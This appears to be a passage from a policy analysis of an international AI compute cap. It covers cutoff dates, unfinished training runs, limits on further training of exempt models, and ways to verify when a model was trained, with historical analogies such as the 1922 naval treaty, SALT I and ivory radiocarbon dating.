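If governments applied a compute cap provisionally from signature, it would bind nine months sooner in Larkfield's case and forbid the month-18 run outright. This would address a problem that an early cutoff leaves open, which is that a model can be dangerous or profitable before the cap takes effect. Larkfield could still rush to train a model between the leak and signature, so governments would need the early cutoff as well.

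Provisional application is easier to leave than a treaty in force. A state can normally end it by telling the others that it does not intend to join, as Russia did in 2009 after provisionally applying the Energy Charter Treaty since 1994. A government may also lack the power to stop a company's training run before its legislature has acted, and some countries strictly protect the legislature's role. In Switzerland, for example, provisional application lapses if the government does not bring the treaty to parliament within six months.

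### Fairness to developers who broke no rule

A developer that trained a model lawfully could fairly complain if a later treaty took the model away. The complaint is strongest if the cutoff date falls before the announcement, because the developer had no warning. It is much weaker if the training run began after governments had published both the cap and the date, because Larkfield would then have been betting that they would change their minds.

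Courts have accepted harsher treatment than this in tax law. In October 1986, the US Congress created a tax deduction for estates that sold shares to employee-ownership plans. That December, an executor named Jerry Carlton bought shares for an estate and sold them to such a plan two days later, losing about $631,000 on the trade but cutting the estate's tax by about $2.5 million. A year later, Congress narrowed the deduction retroactively, from the date it began. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld the change, partly because it reached back only a little over a year. Carlton had followed the law as written and had no warning, so he had a stronger complaint than a developer that knew the cutoff. However, a compute cap would take away something more valuable than a tax break, and courts in other countries might be stricter.

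Governments could compensate developers for models that missed the cutoff, but they would have to exclude runs begun after the announcement. If Larkfield knew it would recover its $1 billion, C would fall to zero and rushing would be worthwhile however small the chance of an exemption.

Governments may object more strongly than companies. If American developers already had several models above the ceiling in month 9 and Chinese developers had none, a cutoff at the announcement date would preserve the American lead for as long as those models stayed useful. China could refuse to sign, whereas exporters affected by the European deforestation law had no such choice. China might also demand a later cutoff, which would give both sides time to rush to train more models, or the withdrawal of all models above the ceiling. The Uruguay Round suggests that rivals can agree on a backdated baseline, but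 that baseline applied to tariffs and did not leave one side with a technology that the other could no longer build.

### Dates that developers foresee, and dates that move

If governments regularly used the announcement as the cutoff, developers would try to finish before it. But rushing is less attractive when they don't know whether a treaty is coming. To finish by month 9, Larkfield would have had to start in month 5, when a 5% chance of a treaty was too low to justify the cost. An announcement cutoff therefore works well if the announcement is a surprise, but badly if the perceived chance of a treaty rises above 10% months before governments publish anything, or if an exemption is worth far more than $10 billion. At V = $50 billion, a 5% chance is worth $2.5 billion, and Larkfield would start in month 5.

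Governments may also give in to pressure and move the date, as the soy traders did. The dispute over the soy moratorium continued after that concession. Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, later passed a law ending incentives for companies that took part in the moratorium, according to ABC News' *Brazilian state law overturns soy moratorium that helped curb Amazon deforestation*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cargill estaria deixando de seguir regras que impedem a compra de soja* relays a report that Cargill, which had used the 2008 date to track its soy, changed its method. There is no evidence that the first change caused these later ones, and opponents of the moratorium had other complaints. But a developer who saw governments move a cutoff once would reasonably put the chance of a second move above one in eight.

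A late concession would be worth less to Larkfield than it was to Brazilian farmers. Land cleared in 2007 could still grow soy when the traders relented in 2014. If training methods improve threefold a year, rivals could lawfully match Larkfield's model about a year after the cap took effect, so an exemption granted two years after that would be nearly worthless. If methods improved more slowly, the exemption would stay valuable for longer, and governments would have to hold to the date for longer too.

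## Unfinished training runs and further training of exempt models

Large training runs last weeks or months, so some will probably be under way on whatever cutoff date governments choose. A treaty needs a rule for these unfinished runs. It also needs a rule for further training of exempt models, because enough of it would turn them into models that governments never agreed to exempt.

### A run that is 60% complete

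Suppose Larkfield's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 60% complete on the cutoff date. It has used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the cap. The table shows how large a model Larkfield could keep under four possible rules, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, both for this run and for one it has barely begun. Under every rule, Larkfield could still train a new model within the cap.

| Rule | Run 60% complete | Run 1% complete | What the rule rewards |
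|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run and discard the model | 0 | 0 | Finishing before the date |
| Let the run finish | 5 | 5 | Starting before the date |
| Freeze the model at its current state | 3 | 0.05 | Using as much compute as possible before the date |
| Count the compute used so far towards the cap | 0 | 1 | No form of hurrying |

If unfinished runs get no exemption, a developer that finishes training even one day after the cap takes effect loses the whole exemption. This gives developers a strong reason to skip safety checks near the end of a run.

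Letting runs finish removes that pressure but encourages developers to start runs just to qualify for the exemption. Starting a run and training for one day costs Larkfield $4.8 million, and an exemption would be worth $10 billion, so starting is worthwhile if the chance of an exemption is better than about 1 in 2,000. Larkfield can put off most of the spending until it knows whether the exemption will hold. Every developer with a large cluster could do the same, including those with no serious plan for a model.

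Freezing the model makes each day matter about equally, since another day of training adds just under 1% of the planned compute. The frozen model would be worse than one designed for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of a run, and a sudden stop cuts off that stage. A developer that knew the rule in advance would plan for this, so freezing still rewards rushing to use compute.

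Counting the compute used so far treats the run as if the cap had always applied. A run that is 1% complete may continue to a total of 10²⁶ FLOP, but one that is 60% complete is already over the limit. If a treaty instead counted only the compute used after the cutoff date, Larkfield could add another 10²⁶ FLOP and finish with a model trained on 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The MIRI draft has no separate rule for runs under way when it takes effect. Governments that discovered a run above the cap would have to halt it, and it could resume only with the approval of the coalition's technical body. Scher and colleagues let existing models stay in use but do not specify how far training must have gone before a model counts as existing. Larkfield's partly trained model would be frozen if it counts, and Larkfield would lose it otherwise.

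### The battleship Mutsu

Naval powers faced the same problem with half-built battleships. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a disarmament conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap every capital ship (battleship or battlecruiser) under construction. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) puts the American share at 15 ships, on which the country had already spent more than $330 million. Some of these ships were over 80% complete.

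Hughes's list also included Japan's new battleship Mutsu, which he described as launched (afloat but unfinished). Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in commission, according to the Australian Press Association. A British estimate in the parliamentary record, Hansard (1921), had said it would probably be completed in the middle of that year. The Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato, accepted the proposed ratio between the fleets but pleaded to keep the ship because of the intense feeling about it in Japan, the Australian and New Zealand Press Association reported.

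Japan kept the Mutsu, which gave it a second ship of the latest design, as Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons in May 1922 (Hansard (1922)). The United States therefore insisted on finishing two of its own, and Britain then had to build two to preserve the ratio. In exchange, the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), required the United States to scrap two older ships and Britain four. Japan gave up the older Settsu. The dispute over whether the Mutsu was finished had added five modern battleships to Hughes's plan, including two that Britain had not begun.

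A compute treaty could break down in a similar way. If China insisted on keeping a model that was nearly finished at the cutoff date, the United States might demand an exemption for a training run of its own, even one it had planned but not started.

The conference also rewarded token starts. A few weeks before it opened, Britain formalised orders for four very large ships purely as bargaining chips, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The Treasury did not intend to pay for them, yet they counted among the ships that Britain gave up. The American side reportedly counted a half-built ship as half a ship when measuring existing strength. If a compute treaty divided exemptions between countries by how much training each had already done, governments would have a reason to start large runs before the count.

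Work on other ships did stop partway. The USS Washington was nearly 76% complete when construction ended on 8 February 1922, two days after the treaty was signed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*. The navy used the hull to test weapons and ship protection, then sank it in 1924. The treaty also let each power convert two ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. A halted AI model could likewise have a permitted use, such as supervised safety research, which might make its owner less determined to finish it.

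Hughes proposed a better rule for smaller warships. Countries could complete any whose keels they had laid by 11 November 1921, the day before his speech. Nobody could hurry to meet that date, because it had passed before anyone outside the American delegation was likely to know of it.

### Missile silos and wind farms

In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict land-based missile launchers according to when construction started. Their *Interim Agreement*, signed on 26 May 1972, barred both countries from starting more after 1 July but let them complete those under "active construction" on the day of signature. Neither provision covered a launcher begun in June. The delegations also agreed to observe the limits from signature, but this did not settle whether such a launcher could be finished, because the ban on new starts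 itself began in July.

Each side checked the other mainly by satellite, so the test depended on how a building site looked from above. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* discusses a later allegation that the Soviet Union broke the ban by building special-purpose silos, which served as launch control facilities. A compute inspector would have a similar difficulty if a treaty's rules depended on what a training run was for.

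The US tax authority, the IRS, has written a more detailed start test. A law of July 2025 ended tax credits for wind and solar projects that enter service after 2027, but spared those whose construction began by 4 July 2026. *Notice 2025-42* (2025) explains what counts as beginning construction. Digging a wind turbine's foundation or installing racks for solar panels counts. Planning, arranging finance, obtaining permits and clearing the site do not. Factory work can count if the builder ordered it beforehand under a binding contract, but parts from a manufacturer's ordinary stock cannot.

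Builders must then keep working. They automatically meet this requirement if the project enters service within four calendar years after the year work began. If it takes longer, they have to show that work was continuous, though the IRS excuses delays caused by problems such as bad weather, permits, shortages and trouble raising money.

Under an older test, builders could also qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost. The IRS withdrew this option for most projects in a notice on 15 August 2025, citing an order from President Trump to prevent "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". Projects that began before 2 September could still use the 5% test (EY, 2025), so builders had a little over two weeks to qualify under the easier rule.

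The remaining test is still lenient because it sets no minimum amount of work. Building one foundation could qualify a large wind farm if its turbines formed a single project. The test excludes projects that exist only on paper but allows projects that have barely started. Developers must keep building, however, which makes a start less valuable to anyone who doesn't intend to finish.

### Boeing's missed deadline

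Governments may find it hard to enforce a completion deadline when a valuable product is almost ready. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act barred regulators, from 27 December 2022, from certifying a new airliner unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing's MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked such a system, so Boeing had to get both certified before that date.

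Boeing missed the deadline. It had argued for an extension on the grounds that pilots who switched between versions of the MAX would be safer with similar cockpits, and its chief executive had said that the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of crash victims opposed an extension. That month, Congress lifted the deadline for aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 law, but required other safety improvements to the MAX. Neither model had been certified by the end of 2025, so both had been further from completion than the deadline might have suggested.

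Congress had in effect stopped requiring completion by the deadline and required only a start. AI developers that expected a similar concession would only need to have a large training run under way on the cutoff date. They could then ask for more time, citing the money already spent and perhaps the danger of leaving a model half-trained. A freeze might be easier to defend politically than a total loss, because the developer would keep something.

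The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would make no such allowance. Construction or upgrading of AI data centres could not "commence or proceed" from the day the bill became law until Congress passed new safeguards and expressly ended the moratorium. Because work could not "proceed", a builder would gain nothing from a token start. A builder could still gain by finishing before the bill became law, but would not know when that would be. The moratorium would leave data centres half-built, and their owners would have strong reasons to lobby against the bill or sue. Stopping a training run wastes less, since the chips can be used for other work the next day.

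### When a training run begins and ends

A treaty that let some runs finish could borrow from the tax rules to decide when a run had begun. Buying chips, collecting data and training small trial models would count as preparation. The run would begin when the developer first adjusted the parameters of the full-sized model, using the chips and settings it had declared.

The MIRI draft defines a training run more broadly, to include large searches for the best training settings if they change a model's parameters. This makes the cap stricter, because the search counts towards the limit. An exemption for runs that started before a cutoff date needs a separate definition, because this one would loosen the exemption by letting a developer claim that its run began with the first search.

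Progress is easier to measure for a training run than for a wind farm, because officials can calculate it as a share of the declared FLOP. Suppose governments let runs finish if they were at least half complete on the cutoff date. Larkfield's run takes about 117 days, so Larkfield would need to start it 58 days before the date and spend around $280 million on compute by then. This rule would end token starts, but it would also create a new deadline at the halfway point, and a developer that was 48% done would have the same temptation to cut corners.

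A run that is allowed to continue also needs a FLOP limit and an end date. The four years that the IRS allows would be far too long, because in that time Larkfield's 100,000 chips, running at half their peak speed, could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twelve times the planned run. If faulty hardware stopped the chips for a week, officials could extend the end date by a week without raising the FLOP limit.

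The end of a run is harder to define than its beginning. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, return to earlier ones when something goes wrong, and move from pre-training to several rounds of post-training. Some keep updating a model after release. A treaty could avoid this problem by exempting a particular set of weights instead of a run. Weights that existed on the cutoff date would be exempt if the developer had records to prove it, and any later change to them would count as further training.

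### Why further training needs its own limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treats any further training of a model that predates it as post-training, and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models. This is meant to prevent large modifications, even to publicly released models that can no longer be withdrawn. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would take about 73 days to reach the post-training limit, assuming 8-bit numbers and half of the chips' peak speed.

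The limit is proportionally much tighter for large models than for small ones. It equals about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.02% of what Larkfield's model would take. Larkfield's 100,000 chips could reach the limit in about half an hour.

Without such a rule, the owner of a large model finished before the cutoff date could keep improving it indefinitely. Larkfield could add about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the first year under the cap, which would bring its model's total to 21 times what rivals could lawfully use. It could also apply new training methods as researchers found them. The earlier estimate that rivals would catch up in about a year assumed that the exempt model stayed the same.

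Allowing unlimited further training would increase the reward for rushing. Suppose it made an exemption worth $40 billion instead of $10 billion. A 5% chance of an exemption, the figure used earlier for a cutoff date that governments might still move, would then be worth $2 billion. Rushing costs $1 billion, so Larkfield would rush despite the early cutoff.

A fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year despite the draft's ban on research, then after two years 10²³ FLOP will achieve what took 9 × 10²³ FLOP at the start. The draft does not count changes to a model's instructions as training, so the owner of an exempt model could also get more from it through better prompts and software tools.

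The limit could prevent an owner from fixing a dangerous flaw, because the fix may need more than 10²³ FLOP. The draft's technical body could authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe. It would have to judge the purpose of the training, which is difficult because teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

Arms treaties have limited the size and purpose of improvements to existing weapons. The 1922 naval treaty let countries add up to 3,000 tons to each battleship they kept, and only for defence against aircraft and submarines. For Japan's Mutsu, 3,000 tons was about 9% of its displacement. With some exceptions, countries could not change the side armour or main guns.

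SALT I was looser. It allowed each side to modernise its missiles, and a shared understanding let silo dimensions grow by 10–15%. A silo made 15% wider and 15% deeper would have about 50% more volume. The treaty also barred converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy". The Soviet Union later put the SS-19, a much larger missile than the one it replaced, into existing silos. The number of launchers stayed within the agreement while the missiles in them improved. Exempt AI models would improve in the same way if a treaty counted them but did not limit their further training.

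### How European rules define a modified model

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines for companies that modify another developer's general-purpose AI model. As a rule of thumb, such a company takes on a provider's legal duties for its modification if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out how much compute that was, the cutoff is a third of a fixed threshold instead. For the most capable class of models, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

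The one-third rule would be far too generous for a compute cap. A third of Larkfield's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is more than the cap allows for an entire new model and over 1,600 times the MIRI limit. A high threshold suited the Commission because it wanted to avoid imposing heavy duties on every company that makes a small adjustment to a model.

The guidelines treat the original developer differently, counting anything it does to the model after the large pre-training run as development of the same model, even after release. Under the AI Act this rule is strict, because the developer keeps its duties however much it changes the model. In a treaty with exemptions it would be lenient, because the developer would keep its exemption too. Negotiators who copied the European wording could allow Larkfield to train its model indefinitely.

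### Updates, mergers and borrowed outputs

Even a strict limit leaves some ordinary development hard to classify, such as the frequent updates many developers make to correct faults or add recent information. The MIRI draft limits each post-training run, but its article on training sets no total for all the runs on one model. Twenty weekly updates of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each would total 10²³ FLOP, although each would be small enough to need no approval.

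A cumulative limit would fit the purpose better, but it would have to count further training across successive versions of the weights. It would also need a rule for models that branch. If Larkfield made a legal version and a medical version of its exempt model, each with 6 × 10²² FLOP of further training, the total would be 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the limit, although neither version would exceed it alone. Counting the training between the exempt original and each version separately would allow both. This seems reasonable if the concern is how far any one model has moved from the original.

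Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging their parameters. This takes almost no compute, so a limit on further training would barely restrict it. If the treaty treated the merged model as new and assigned it the training compute of both parents, a merger of two exempt models would exceed the cap and be illegal. But adding the parents' totals would count any shared training twice. The legal and medical versions share the original 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which a sensible rule would count once before adding the two later rounds of training.

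The hardest case is a new model trained on an exempt model's outputs. The developer trains it from scratch and stays within the cap, so the developer has not modified the exempt model. But the new model may still gain some of the exempt model's abilities with much less compute than they originally took.

Counting the compute used to produce the outputs, as the European rules do for synthetic data, would make little difference under a high cap. Generating a word fragment takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate a trillion fragments. That is 2% of a 10²⁶ cap, but twice the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴.

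A stricter rule could add the exempt model's training compute to the new model's total. Any model trained on Larkfield's outputs would then exceed the cap. But text written by AI models is now common on the public internet, so a developer could break the rule by accidentally collecting a few pages of Larkfield's outputs. Governments would need to apply the rule only when the outputs exceeded a set share of the training data, or only when the developer had used them deliberately.

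The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques offers another way to handle training on an exempt model's outputs, at least for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, because the draft covers data generation. Officials could decide whether to allow such training without deciding whether the result was a new model or a copy. If they allowed it freely, developers would gain more from finishing an exempt model before the cutoff date.

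## Proving when a model was trained

A rule that exempts models by age gives developers a reason to pass off a new model as an old one. If the cutoff were month 24, when the cap takes effect, Larkfield could secretly train a forbidden model in month 30 and claim to have finished it in month 22. If inspectors believed the lie, it would be worth as much to Larkfield as rushing to finish a model before the cutoff, which was $10 billion in the earlier example. Inspectors therefore need evidence of a model's age that does not depend on its owner's word.

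### What a developer has to show

With one reliable record from before the cutoff date, Larkfield can prove that a particular set of weights existed by then. Proving that Larkfield did no forbidden training after the cutoff is much harder, because inspectors would have to account for all its chips over the whole period. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that task into confirming that developers describe their declared computing truthfully, that known data centres do no large undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

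A cap requires proof that a model was trained before the cap took effect and proof that no further training has happened since, but only the first decides whether the model is exempt. If the treaty exempts a set of weights rather than a training run, the first proof also helps with the second. Further training changes the weights, so a file that still matches its pre-cap record has not been trained further. The developer might still have trained a separate copy in secret.

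### Registering a hash

The simplest record is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file. Before the cutoff date, Larkfield runs its weights through the formula and sends the result to a registrar, who stores it with the date. Years later, an inspector can run the same formula on the file Larkfield says is exempt. If the two results match, the file is the one Larkfield registered.

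The table gives the first eight of the 64 characters that a common formula, SHA-256, produces for three very short files.

| Contents of the file | Start of the hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba |
| Hello | 185f8db3 |
| hello world | b94d27b9 |

Capitalizing one letter in a file changes its whole hash, and so would a tiny change to one of a model's trillion parameters. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to reconstruct a model from its hash. Larkfield can therefore register its model's hash without revealing the model, and cannot substitute a better model later.

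A registered hash of a model's weights proves that somebody had those weights by the registration date. It does not show how much earlier the model was trained, who trained it, on what data or with how much compute. This matters little for an exemption based on a model's age, since any model that existed by the deadline qualifies and an inspector can run it later to check that it works.

The United States and China could each keep a copy of the list, so they would not have to trust the same registrar. Developers could also use a public ledger. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used Bitcoin's ledger to show that its authors had written down their plans before seeing any results. For three steps of the study, however, the ledger entry came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, and the authors concede that only their own logs support the order of events. A developer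 that registered a model 22 minutes after the cutoff would likewise have only its own logs to show that it had trained the model in time.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes prototype software that records hashes while it trains simple models and lets anyone compare a file with them later. The main practical difficulty is that developers often run a slightly different file from the one they trained. They commonly convert the weights to less precise numbers to save memory, and *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that a hash no longer matches after any change to the weights. Larkfield could register every version it planned to use, or an inspector could repeat the conversion from the registered original.

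### Repeating parts of the training

A hash is not enough if Larkfield says a file differs from a registered one only by a small amount of permitted further training. Inspectors would then need to know how Larkfield produced the new weights.

The main method began as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save a model's weights at regular intervals, along with the training settings and a record of the data used at each step. An inspector loads one saved version, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with what the developer saved. The inspector allows a margin of difference because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. If training started from an existing model, the developer must supply the record for that model too.

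Such a record shows how a developer trained a model, but not when. Jia and colleagues suggest timestamping it or publishing it in a public ledger so that nobody else can claim to have published first. Either step would also date the record for a treaty.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted the idea to international agreements. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and the saved versions of the model. At first, it would hand over only hashes of the transcript. Later, it would open the transcript inside a small data centre that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training there without the developer's secrets leaving the data centre.

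*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that can be used alongside the repeats and takes less compute. A language model's memorisation of a passage is strongest just after training on it, then fades. An inspector can therefore check whether each saved version has freshly memorised the data that the transcript lists for that stage. The effect appeared in a small version of GPT-2 and in published models of up to a billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger ones. Testing 1% of the data would take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

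None of these methods gives a guarantee, and researchers have found ways to defeat some earlier versions. The protocol from Choi and colleagues also does not cover reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, because the developer cannot list the data in advance.

Repeating even a small part of a very large training run takes a lot of compute. Repeating one per cent of Larkfield's run would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times what the MIRI draft allows for an entire new model. Inspectors with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would need almost twelve days to do it.

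Work from 2026 has made the records easier to produce and check. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built software that takes a quick fingerprint of the weights after every step and adds it to a signed record that the developer should not be able to edit afterwards. In their tests, the software repeated about 1% of the steps, and it slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by up to 19%. A 19% slowdown would add 22 days to Larkfield's 117-day run, a delay that a developer racing towards a cutoff date would want to avoid. A trillion-parameter model would be 500 times larger than any that Liu and Sharma tested.

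*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) covers only fine-tuning, the adjustment of an existing model, so its method would suit a limit on further training of exempt models. The developer seals its training records before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. An auditor who repeats ten steps out of 200 at random has a 5% chance of catching a false step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. Xia and colleagues therefore directed more checks at steps with unusual figures. This cut the typical time for an equally reliable audit by 49% and 67% in two experiments, but raised it by 38% in a third.

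### Records of chip use

Training on Larkfield's scale also leaves traces outside the model. If the company says it trained one model on 100,000 chips from month 18 to month 22, its electricity bills, chip logs and any cloud invoices should match that claim. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud providers' usage and billing records as available now. These records include chip-hours, chip types and power draw, but do not cover chips in a company's own data centre.

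These records are more useful for disproving a claim than for proving one. If they show that Larkfield's chips were serving customers throughout those months, its claim is false. Records showing that the chips were used for training wouldn't prove the claim, though, because Larkfield may have been training a different model.

Shavit proposed a way to link chips to particular models. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explained it. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the estimate assumes 10 million chips, about half the number in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

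Most of this equipment does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses devices attached to chips that could issue receipts for training, but checking those receipts without exposing secrets is still a partly unsolved problem. Even a perfect system would have no record of anything before it was installed. If governments installed it when the cap took effect, it could help expose later training but could not show that a model was trained before the cap.

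### What a model knows, and what ivory contains

A model's knowledge can also show that it is newer than its owner claims. If it can describe an election held in month 26 without looking anything up, some of its training happened after that election. But a lack of recent knowledge does not prove that a model is old. Developers often stop collecting text months before they finish a model, and they could train one on old text alone, so a model that knows of nothing after month 20 might still date from month 30.

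A model's weights are little help in dating it. Thakur and Khoury's test for whether two models share an ancestor correctly separated three relatives of LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated models, but it does not show which of two relatives came first.

Ivory carries much better evidence of its age. Most international trade in African elephant ivory has been illegal since 1990, but many countries continued to let dealers sell older pieces. Open-air nuclear tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere by the mid-1960s, and the level has fallen since, so the amount in a piece of ivory shows roughly when it grew. The newest ivory is at the base of a tusk, so a sample from there gives the approximate date of the elephant's death.

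In 2016 the geochemist Thure Cerling and colleagues published dates for 231 ivory samples from 14 large shipments that officials seized between 2002 and 2014. About 90% came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure, and only one sample was more than six years old. Old stockpiles therefore supplied very little of this ivory. The study is weaker evidence about sellers' honesty, because smugglers do not usually have to tell a customer or an official how old their goods are.

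A test of ivory on open sale is more directly relevant to exemptions. In 2018 the campaign group Avaaz published radiocarbon dates for 109 pieces it had bought in ten European countries, where dealers could sell worked ivory without a certificate only if it dated from before March 1947. About three-quarters of the pieces were newer than that, and about a fifth dated from after the international ban. Avaaz opposes the ivory trade and did not buy a random sample, but the result suggests that sellers' claims about age are unreliable when age makes goods legal and nobody checks it.

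Even radiocarbon dating is more useful for rejecting a claimed date than for confirming one. The tip of a tusk forms long before the elephant dies, so a carving made from it can give an old date even if hunters killed the animal recently. A new model trained on old text can likewise appear older than it is, and it has no equivalent of radioactive decay to help date it.

### Registration by the cutoff, and claims that come later

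Developers need to register by the cutoff date because a hash proves only that a file existed when they registered it. Registering takes little effort. Hashing a two-terabyte model at a gigabyte per second takes about half an hour, so Larkfield could register every version it saves.

Setting the cutoff date in the past discourages rushing, but it makes registration harder because developers can't backdate a registration. Suppose the cutoff is the start of talks in month 0, and Larkfield first hears of it in month 9. A hash registered that day would show only that the model existed by month 9, and Larkfield could have completed its 117-day training run twice since the cutoff.

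Governments could close the gap by opening a register before they begin to negotiate, although developers might take that as the first sign of a cap. Companies could also start on their own. Shavit suggested in 2023 that responsible developers publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs.

Some developers will miss the deadline for innocent reasons, and a treaty could let them claim an exemption late if they meet a higher standard of proof. Openly published models are easy to date because the websites that host them and the people who downloaded them have dated copies. For a private model, Larkfield should have to produce a dated copy or hash from an outsider with nothing to gain, such as a backup company. It should also supply a transcript that inspectors can partly repeat, and chip records that match the transcript. If Larkfield has only its own transcript and logs, the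 claim should fail, because Larkfield could have written both after the cutoff.

### Who bears the burden of proof

The 1994 American ban on large ammunition magazines put the burden of proof on the government. Manufacturers could still make large magazines for the police and for export, but the law required these to carry a serial number showing that they were made after the ban. Regulations also required a label restricting them to official use or export. Older magazines needed no mark. The law presumed that a magazine without such a serial number was legal to own, and if an owner claimed to be exempt, prosecutors had to prove otherwise.

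The marks identified new magazines instead of exempt ones, so an unmarked magazine counted as old whatever its real age. This rule was reasonable for owners, few of whom would have kept receipts for something so cheap. But officials had to rely on the word of sellers who profited from calling their goods old, including the importers of millions of foreign magazines.

For machine guns, by contrast, American law puts the burden of proof on the owner. Private buyers can own only those lawfully registered by May 1986, and an unregistered gun does not become legal because its owner says it is old. This approach suits a compute cap better, because there are far fewer large models than magazines and developers already hold the evidence of when their models were trained. Liu and Sharma also want to put the burden on whoever trained the model, since readers of scientific papers cannot afford to repeat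 every training run.

Developers might refuse to cooperate. Shavit compares this to refusing a financial audit, which is treated as a sign of guilt, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspections allow a similar presumption. Developers could cooperate without giving trade secrets to a rival, because a hash reveals no secrets and inspectors could examine transcripts inside the trusted data centre. This makes it fairer to treat refusal as a sign of guilt.

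The standard of proof should depend on what is at stake. If Larkfield cannot show that it trained its model before the cap took effect, it should lose the exemption. But a government should have to prove that Larkfield's managers trained the model illegally before punishing them for it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) stresses that anyone who relies on technical tests must allow for both false alarms and missed cases, so a developer that fails one test should be able to ask for another.

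### Models that a state kept secret

A government might have trained a large model in secret before the cutoff date. If inspectors discovered it later, the government could say it had owned the model since before the cutoff. Without a register, other countries would struggle to disprove this. If the treaty exempted only registered models, that defence would fail even if true.

A government could register a military model without admitting that the model exists. It could combine the hashes of all the files in a classified archive into a single hash and publish only that. Rivals would not learn how many models the archive held, or whether it held any. If the hashes were combined in a Merkle tree, the government could later reveal one file's entry without exposing the others. Choi and colleagues suggest the same structure for developers who want to reveal only part of their training data.

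Rivals might refuse to exempt models that they had no chance to count. A treaty could therefore require each government to declare its models confidentially to the inspectors by the cutoff date, and deny an exemption to any model it left out. Governments would then have to weigh keeping a model secret against keeping the right to use it.

Neither rule would expose a model that a government had hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty plans and found that four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work, but both methods check only training that a developer has reported. Scher and colleagues would also rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but uncertain in effect, because success depends on how many people took part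 in the hidden training and how loyal they are. A model trained before the cutoff would predate the inspections, so former staff might be the best source of evidence about it.

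## The threat to withdraw exempt models, and whether it is believed

Larkfield would have much less reason to hurry if it expected governments to withdraw its model later, because finishing early would gain it only a short period of use. The threat would not depend on a cutoff date, but governments would have to carry it out after people had come to rely on the models.

### Houses on a flood plain

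Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best to carry out once others have acted. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain where society would be better off without houses. If everyone knew the government would never build dams and levees there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But once houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders foresee this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams.

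The government in the example knows what its policies will do and wants what is best for society, but it decides again at each stage, when the houses already exist. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that people who have watched officials rescue earlier flood victims may not believe a promise to stop doing so.

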